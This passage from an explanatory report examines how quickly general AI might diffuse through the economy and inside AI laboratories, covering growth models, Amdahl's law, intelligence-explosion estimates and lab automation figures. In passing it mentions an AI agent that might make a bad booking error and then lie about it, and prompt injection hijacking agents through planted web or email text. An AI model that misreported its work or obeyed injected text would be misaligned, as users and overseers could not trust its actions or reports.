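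Cotra made a more general version of this argument to Narayanan. She said the first explosive consequence would need only one adopter, while replacing every last job would depend on the most conservative adopters, in fields such as medicine and law. She was especially concerned about harmful uses, because regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain them as they do helpful uses. Narayanan agreed that the world would face massive risks before full automation, but he thought many of those risks existed without AI and that it was unclear how much AI added to them.

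Governments can also remove some of the obstacles that stop a hospital from using general AI. A defence ministry can change many of its own procedures, doesn't need an insurer to accept its paperwork, and has a reason to hurry when a rival makes progress. Using a general AI for advice is particularly easy, since a minister can consult it as she would an aide, without reorganising the ministry.

The figures for 2025 are still weak evidence that this is happening. The survey measured how often officials used AI, not what they decided with it, and $800 million is roughly a thousandth of annual US defence spending. Armed forces also need equipment, and the AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers where it requires robots or rebuilt factories. Both camps agreed in the joint statement in Asterisk that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including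 government decision-making, but a government that feared losing a war might not follow that recommendation.

Average adoption could be a poor guide to the effects of a general AI. Hospitals' slowness to adopt one would not protect people from an army or a criminal group that used one. But this argument is about where the first large effects would appear, and is not a reason to expect hospital billing offices to change sooner.

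### Can a laboratory finish a general AI on its own?

Krueger asks readers to imagine that OpenAI got real AI tomorrow. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that could happen, because they regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, and think it has to develop through use.

They dispute Krueger's premise rather than his reasoning from it, as their concession in the joint statement shows. But if they are right, the situation he describes will never occur, because most of the slow work of deployment would already be done by the time a system was general.

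Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean. If they define a system's ability to include its environment, little follows, because one could give the system in the laboratory another name and still ask whether it could do a consultant's job. The more interesting claim is that a system can learn some necessary skills only inside real organisations. On this view, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, each round of progress has to wait until the previous round's systems are in wide use. The article also gives the reply that a superhuman programmer might have acquired general skills, such as planning and managing its own work, that let it advance in other fields with little feedback.

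Narayanan tests whether models understand their context by playing rock-paper-scissors with each new one and letting it go first. He always wins because he sees its choice before making his own. When he asked one model why he was so good at the game, it told him he must be good at reading robot minds. It failed to account for the fact that players normally move simultaneously, whereas people in a chat take turns. He saw a stark improvement between versions of GPT-4 and attributed it to extra training in context awareness. If he was right, the laboratory fixed at least part of the problem through training, although the later GPT-4o was worse in one respect, because it responded as if it were human.

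The dispute is largely about how many real examples a system needs. As Cotra understood it, the laboratories hoped that after perhaps 10 million rounds of practice on video games, a system might need only 10,000 real examples to learn a profession such as law, instead of 10 million. If the same were true of billing, an office that handles 1,000 appeals a week would supply the 10,000 examples in ten weeks. It would take about 190 years to supply 10 million, although a thousand such offices could do it in ten weeks if they pooled their records.

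Pooling makes the limit much less severe, but a thousand hospitals would first have to accept a system that couldn't yet do the job. Narayanan's speed limit comes from that kind of reluctance. If 10,000 examples were enough, one willing hospital could supply them. Patel also expects the benefit of more copies to shrink, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand much less. The AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, so its maker had a lot of information about real work without any formal hospital project. But those conversations seldom include what happened afterwards, such as whether the insurer paid.

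Cotra suspects that much of the trouble comes from AI lacking two skills, noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. If both reached human level, reliability might improve in many jobs at once. Narayanan agreed that the capability–reliability gap didn't logically have to take long to close, though he thought it probably would. He would find experiments most convincing if developers produced, wholly or mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

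Even if a finished general AI can't come straight out of a laboratory, weaker systems could do some of the work that Krueger describes. A commenter on his post imagines a "Kinda Fake AI", which is today's AI with another year of uneven progress. Integrating it would take effort, but large companies and new ones would find it worthwhile. It would write good first messages to customers and get through bureaucracy cheaply. The commenter expects that real AI would then arrive in a world that had, with luck, largely adapted. Someone replied that this was too optimistic about the near future, but agreed that friction might start to disappear faster than society can adapt, even before real AI exists.

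Such adaptation could also make the last step faster. Suppose insurers agree to accept appeals from today's limited agents, and standard contracts settle who pays for errors. A general AI that arrives five years later could use the same channels and contracts from its first day. The gradual start would have removed some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow the rest of deployment.

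### Narayanan's assistant test

In April 2025 Cotra suggested that Narayanan might change his mind if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said that this would "definitely be a big shift". He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such agents within a week because they thought only capability was missing. Developers had since run into unreliability, high costs, missing context and prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or an email hijacks the agent. He said he would significantly change his assessment if developers overcame all these barriers within a year or two, even for one application.

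OpenAI's dots come close to Cotra's description. They would not fail the test just because their payments need confirmation, since many people would want a human assistant to ask before spending their money.

Scores on computer tasks are less encouraging. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer to complete tasks, the reported rate of full completion was 20.6% in June 2026. Later scores are not comparable because they give credit for unfinished work, which partly explains why they look higher. Under such a scheme, an agent might earn 90% for getting nine of the ten steps in booking a flight right, even if it failed to pay for the ticket. Benchmark tasks may be harder than most people's errands, but it is hard to describe an agent as working out of the box when it leaves about four in five benchmark tasks unfinished.

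Narayanan's test therefore remains unmet near the end of the period Cotra named, unless dots turn out to be much more dependable than those scores suggest. This fits Narayanan's expectation that the barriers would take time to overcome, but it fits equally well with Patel's view that the models still can't learn on the job. A pass would have been more informative. We can learn little from the failure about how fast a general AI would spread, because a system that can't reliably book a flight is not a general AI.

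Unreliability at ordinary tasks is also poor evidence that general AI is far away. In their joint statement of November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* camp agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book London by accident, whereas they thought an AI might make a mistake that bad and then lie about it. The *AI 2027* camp thought developers would probably fix such flaws within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer. Yet Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was then 2030. On his view, AI could go from failing to book a flight reliably to matching the best human experts in a year or so, and anyone waiting for a dependable assistant as the first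 warning would have very little time left.

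## How much can the slowest steps hold back everything else?

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to reach patients. Two of those years go on desk research, such as reading papers and designing molecules, and the other ten on laboratory work, trials and approval. If a general AI did all the desk research in an afternoon, the drug would still take ten years, so development would be only 1.2 times as fast.

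Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program that must run partly in sequence. If a share s of the total time becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

For the drug, s is 2/12. If desk research becomes ten times faster, the programme takes 10.2 years. As k grows without limit, s/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s), which is 1.2. Going from ten times faster to infinitely fast saves only about ten weeks.

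In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that even if AI greatly speeds up early medical research, a discovery that fails in trials, or that nobody can manufacture at scale, never helps a patient. He compares discovery to the space shuttle Challenger, which had excellent engines but broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold.

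Amdahl's law treats the other ten years as fixed, but better desk research might change them. If better design raised the share of candidate drugs that succeed from one in ten to one in five, companies would need half as many trials for each success. The law also covers only the time one drug takes. Companies could start ten times as many programmes at once and, if they found enough patients, clinics and money, get ten times as many drugs a decade later. Slow steps can therefore delay the first results by years, but the eventual change can still be large.

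### From one project to an economy

An economy does many things at once, so economists describe it with a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amounts of different tasks that people and machines do. For two equally weighted groups of tasks, A and B, a common version is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one group makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the economy needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, enough of one can make up for almost any shortage of the other.

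With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½/A + ½/B). If A and B are both 1, total output is 1. If machines then increase A without limit, ½/A approaches zero and total output approaches 2. Unlimited output in half the economy's tasks therefore only doubles the total, just as making half of a job instant only doubles its speed under Amdahl's law.

However, this calculation assumes that the people who used to do A stay idle. If they moved to B and did it as well as the people already there, B would double too, and total output would be 4. The table shows the factor by which total output would grow under different assumptions if machines did unlimited amounts of the automated tasks.

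| Elasticity | Half of tasks automated, displaced workers idle | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, displaced workers idle | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 32 | 320 |

Economists on both sides of the argument about AI and growth use elasticities within this range, so two people can agree that AI will automate 90% of tasks and still estimate results that differ by a factor of 100.

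### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as perhaps the next phase of automation, after steam, electricity and semiconductors. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the outcome in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), growth can stay limited even with nearly complete automation, because of what economists call Baumol effects. Goods that machines make become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, so growth comes to depend on essential things that are hard to improve. But if AI fully automated both production and research, growth could become explosive.

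One of the three, Charles Jones, has since tried to quantify this with Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". They estimate that since 1950, American machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most productivity growth came from handing more tasks to the faster-improving machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of the growth since then would not have happened.

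No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this their "heroic measurement". ChatGPT's answers imply that the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023 for American business as a whole. When Jones and Tonetti halve the estimated rate of automation, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year, so the result depends heavily on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates.

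They set the elasticity at 0.3, which makes the gains from even unlimited automation modest. Software is about 2% of American output, and unlimited software would raise total output by less than 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of output and AI did all of it without limit, the total would rise by less than a fifth. This calculation is the closest to general AI as defined here, since the definition covers only cognitive work. But it assumes that displaced office workers stay idle, and it excludes anything the AI might invent.

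Their full simulation does include invention. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti run it at two speeds:

- If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth.
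- If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income is impossible, so the second run presumably stops being a realistic forecast before then. The numbers are also preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones, quotes 13% rather than 9.6% growth for 2040 in the fast case. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

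Slow growth would not guarantee safety. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but make the dangers arrive sooner. Building something useful requires every link to hold, but someone using AI to attack the financial system may only have to break one.

### If machines can build more machines

In a review written at the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu consider what happens if AI can replace people in every task, including building chips and robots. They call growth above 30% a year explosive. A country can now spend this year's output on more machines, but it can't quickly add more workers. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, the country could expand both its equipment and its workforce by building more machines, and a shortage of people would no longer hold back growth.

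A technical note by the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note*, gives the growth rate of such an economy:

g = s·q − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest, q is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti assume that Americans invest 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that the country starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so q is 0.4. At those values, a fully automated economy would grow by only 3% a year. To grow by 30%, it would need a q of 1.75, which means a typical machine would have to produce output worth its own price in about seven months. Growth that fast therefore requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce, as well as full automation.

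Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers could be cheap enough for explosive growth. They use estimates of how much computation a human brain performs to put the hardware cost of one AI worker at about $15,000. At that price, growth would pass 30% a year if people saved about 20% of output, which is normal for a Western country. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, the hardware would cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced to reach the same growth rate. They accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at the prices of the time. But they estimate that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, so it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

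Their figure leaves out robots. They mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, people would have to save about 83% of output under their formula. If only one in four did, the required saving rate would be about 40%, which is high but has precedents in East Asia. Mass production would probably make robots cheaper, though nobody knows by how much.

A larger AI workforce can also invent better machines, which adds a second loop through research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of how much harder new ideas become to find as easier ones run out. They still calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by at least about 60%, because better technology would make up the difference. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

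Bottlenecks also explain why steady automation might produce sudden growth. The last tasks people do are the most valuable to automate, because they hold back everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks left to people. If machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, annual growth is about 2% divided by f. It starts at 2%, is still only 4% after fifty years, and reaches 20% after ninety.

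### An economy in a simulator

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates this feedback. People invest in chips and research, the extra computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the larger output pays for further investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

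Growth in the model was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and still became explosive around full automation, even after three obstacles were added. These were investors who doubt that full automation is possible, companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers who never find other tasks.

Part of this growth is temporary. With GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, the formula behind the earlier table gives a limit on the gains from partial automation. Even if AI could do unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks and workers moved to the rest, output could grow to at most about 2.5 times its starting level. An economy growing at 20% a year would grow that much in five years, and then slow down unless AI had learned more tasks by then.

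Potlogea and Ho do not defend GATE's dates. In its default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and the recommended investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion. One reason these figures are so high is that the AIs in GATE can do every kind of work without robots. GATE also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, so the simulation skips most of what this report calls deployment. The hospital's negotiations with its insurer, for example, take no time. GATE is useful for showing that bottlenecks between tasks need not prevent fast growth, but it can't show how soon it would start.

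### Where the two sides differ

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said that thoughtful people's estimates of AI's effect on growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to a peak growth rate of 1,000% or more. Cotra thinks each camp relies on a different stretch of history. Those who expect little change start from the steady 2% a year that Karpathy described, while those who expect much faster growth look at the last ten thousand years, over which growth has sped up a great deal. Cotra sees no law that fixes growth at 2%.

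Other models give results in between. RAND, a research organisation, estimates that growth would average 3.8 percentage points a year higher if AI could replace people completely than if it could only assist them. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists an estimate by the economists Korinek and Suh of about 18% growth a year if full automation arrives within twenty years.

Much of the difference comes from the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer work that puts it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because the measured elasticity includes the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. Erdil and Besiroglu use a review that gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

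The history of computers supports Jones and Tonetti. Computing power has grown rapidly since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

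But the elasticity only measures how much a bottleneck holds back everything else while it lasts. We can't use data on computers to estimate how long AI's bottlenecks would last, because computers could not learn the remaining tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, mentions a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

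So the share of tasks that AI can eventually do matters even more. Jones and Tonetti suggest several tasks that people may keep doing for decades, including running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If 3% of tasks always needed a person, growth in their simulation would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, however good AI became at the other 97%. In their slower run, this future looks the same as the explosive one for the next 75 years, so people would get little warning from economic statistics about which one they were in.

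There is little direct evidence about the last few percent. Frey thinks much practical knowledge can't be written down, and notes that foreign delegations had to visit Ford's factories because blueprints did not contain what they needed. This is a difficulty for an AI that learns from documents, but less so for a robot that can work in the factory and watch, as the delegations did. Erdil and Besiroglu address a different worry, that some tasks might need vastly more computing power than others. They think even a very large gap would delay full automation by 30 to 40 years at most.

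Laws could also reserve tasks for people, as the rules on radiologists' signatures already do. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for long if breaking them made a country many times richer. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took both abroad from the 1780s, and the government gave up the bans by the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect, because a country that wants to protect its own patients only has to enforce the rule in its own hospitals. Some voters might accept becoming poorer than their neighbours as a result.

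### Chips, robots and power

Even if a general AI could do every office job, a shortage of computing hardware could limit how much work it did at first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware then in existence could run at most 100 million simulated human workers, compared with 165 million people in the American labour force. Companies have installed many more chips since then, but AI workers would have to share them with existing uses.

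More chips require more factories. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's model, cites a study of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, from the start of construction to production. Chips also wear out quickly. Those in one American supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average, so the model assumes that 30% of the world's computing hardware fails each year. In the model, owners therefore have to spend heavily just to keep the number of AI workers constant.

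Each processor needs memory chips, a building, cooling and electricity, and these are weak links in Jones and Tonetti's sense. If processor production doubled but the supply of memory or power did not, the extra processors would sit unused. The GATE paper lists electricity supply and chip-making capacity among the constraints its model doesn't fully capture, so the model's growth rates may be too high for this reason as well.

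The limits set by land and energy are much further off. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that built-up land could expand roughly a hundredfold. An economy growing at 30% a year would take more than 17 years to become a hundred times larger, so land and energy leave room for well over a decade of explosive growth, even if nobody learns to use them more efficiently.

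It is harder to say how fast anyone could build the power stations and robots. Cotra expects AI that beats the best human experts at all computer work by the early 2030s. She thinks that, with people doing the physical labour at first, such systems might need only another year or two to control enough robots to run the chip factories and gather the raw materials themselves. Past growth has been much slower. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, where growth held at around 10% a year and peaked at around 15%, as the best precedent for rapid building. China could copy factories that existed elsewhere, which a robot economy could not always do. But China had to train people for every new factory, while new robots could start with what earlier ones had learned.

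The first two years are easier to predict. A chip factory takes about two years to build, so a general AI that arrived tomorrow would have to run during that time on chips from factories that are already working or under construction. More efficient software could get more work out of those chips.

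## Could AI research accelerate inside the laboratories first?

A laboratory can improve the software that runs on its existing chips without waiting for new chip factories to open. It can also use its own AI systems for that work without approval from a hospital, an insurer or, usually, a regulator. If this made AI research much faster, capabilities could advance a long way while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy the previous year's tools.

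### The easiest customer

Internal use is a laboratory's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. It avoids most of the obstacles the billing office faces. The people who built the model are also its users, so nobody has to sell it to them. The work is almost all code, data and text, which a model can reach as soon as someone gives it access. Many experiments produce a result within hours, and a failed one usually wastes only computing time.

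Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, both for reasons like these and because doing so would give a company a major edge over its competitors. The paper's many authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also note that few rules apply, and that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify what it has to report.

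A lot of AI research is also fairly routine. Clark points out in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that many researchers' tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours. The best models at that point succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, so somebody still had to check the results.

Claude produces code faster than people at Anthropic can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Review is now the slow step, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The billing office had the same problem with clerks who checked letters. But a laboratory can relax its own review rules whenever it likes, unlike a hospital, which must follow the law on who signs a radiology report.

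### From I. J. Good to *AI 2027*

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that this doesn't follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the process might depend on something the machines can't supply.

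François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected more broadly in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture, so no mind can become vastly more capable by working on itself alone. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because scientists invent tools that help later scientists. Yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists has grown enormously.

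The point about surroundings is less of a problem for a laboratory than for a lone machine, because a laboratory's AI systems can read most of what people have written, run experiments and work in large groups. The comparison with science is harder to answer, but science may have kept a steady pace only because the number of scientists happened to grow about as fast as the problems got harder. If AI expanded the research workforce much faster than universities could, the pace might not stay steady.

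*AI 2027* sets this loop inside a single company, where AI takes over the programming first and then the rest of the research. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, still tracks the first step. It calls this milestone the "automated coder" and considers it reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

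### How the loop could speed up or fizzle out

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the dispute with an imaginary laboratory in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The laboratory starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

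Eth and Davidson capture the difference in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. To double efficiency once, a laboratory has to multiply its cumulative research by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. By then the laboratory also has twice as many AI researchers, so the time needed changes by a factor of

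2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last if r = 1.2, so progress speeds up, and about 1.19 times as long if r = 0.8, so progress slows down.

When they wrote, Eth and Davidson thought AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They guessed that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI could do all the research. The table shows what would follow if the first doubling took one month and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

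| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

In the first year, the starting speed matters at least as much as whether r is above or below 1, which is what people usually argue about. Even at r = 0.7, the software becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months, just after AI has become good enough to do the research. At r = 3, the model implies infinite efficiency before the end of the third month, which is impossible. r would have to fall as software approached whatever physical limits exist, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

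The starting speed depends largely on how many AI researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that ran for up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error.

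This assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop using the same chips to serve its customers. In a much less favourable case described by Forethought, the first such systems would have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The leading companies already employ about that many researchers, though later improvements would make the copies cheaper to run.

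### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the past, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Nobody can yet measure it in a laboratory where AI does all the research. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle.

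Eth and Davidson raised the estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some ways of making AI more useful, such as extra training after the main training run. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, while their hypothetical laboratory does not. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and the final range allows for either rapid acceleration or acceleration that soon dies out.

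A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, and in one of those it runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if AI did all the research, nothing else held it back and software efficiency was at first doubling every four and a half months. Under those conditions, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

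The data behind these estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which misses useful work done elsewhere. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the growing supply of chips, which would make r look too high. On the other hand, a count of researchers can't capture the effect of AI researchers becoming cleverer as well as more numerous, and one very good researcher might have an idea that a million mediocre ones never would.

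*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two kinds of improvement. In this model, greater efficiency lets a company get more AI research out of the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks are weak links in the sense of the previous section, so extra copies of an AI add little while people still have to do an essential step. A laboratory could have 20 million AI programmers and still have to wait for a few people to decide which experiments to run.

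### Can clever researchers do without more chips?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If they need more experiments for every advance, a fixed stock of chips will limit their progress no matter how many researchers there are. They might need fewer experiments if they designed them better.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined the accounts of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If a company can easily substitute computing power for staff, it should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. The four companies did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which is high enough for plentiful AI labour to make up for a shortage of chips.

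Whitfill and Wu then got the opposite answer by counting the full-scale experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. If a company has ten times as much computing power for research as before, but its best model also takes ten times as much to train, it can still run only the same number of these experiments. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

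Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into final training runs, and 90% into experiments. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but they are far apart, and the result depends on this ratio. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the true ratio changed much over time, their estimate based on full-scale experiments could be badly wrong.

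Small experiments can sometimes replace big ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But many improvements work well only in large models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that training methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Small experiments might therefore miss the best ideas, and a laboratory whose supply of chips stopped growing might run out of improvements that work at the scale it can reach.

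OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thinks AI labour is worth taking chips away from other research. But the starting share is unknown and was probably tiny, so we can't infer from the growth how many experiments OpenAI could do without.

Long training runs could slow the loop too, since the largest can take three months or more. But a laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training rather than to build a bigger model. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain, which a laboratory could use to train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. It could also keep improving a finished model with shorter rounds of training. Nobody has measured how much progress this would allow, either.

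### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, just as doubled pull requests did not mean twice as much useful software.

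The company's newer index is more relevant here. It tracks how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that people supervise only at a high level. According to Chan and colleagues, the share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a consistent bias in their judgement would affect the result. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

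These two findings are consistent. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On this simple calculation, the pace would double only when Claude's share reached half. The index gives no direct evidence of acceleration, but it is too early to conclude that none will come.

In early September 2026, OpenAI announced in a blog post that it had reached an "automated research intern" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). This is a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. The label "intern" is apt, because people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing no clear improvement.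 GPT-6 also fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

AI models do better on tests of research ability when the answers are easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later.

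Open-ended research is harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample. A different automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than in the main programme.

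Models may also be acquiring some judgement about what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude with its human researchers on decisions that had come up in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is more relevant to the loop than another rise in the amount of code, because many people expected deciding what to try to be among the last tasks left to humans. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing which project to pursue.

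### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these measurements to ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one number. Judging from past AI models, a one-point gain takes roughly 15% more training computing power, or an equivalent gain in efficiency. In their model, each additional point must make research at least 15% more productive to sustain the acceleration.

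They then estimated how much productivity had actually risen with each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

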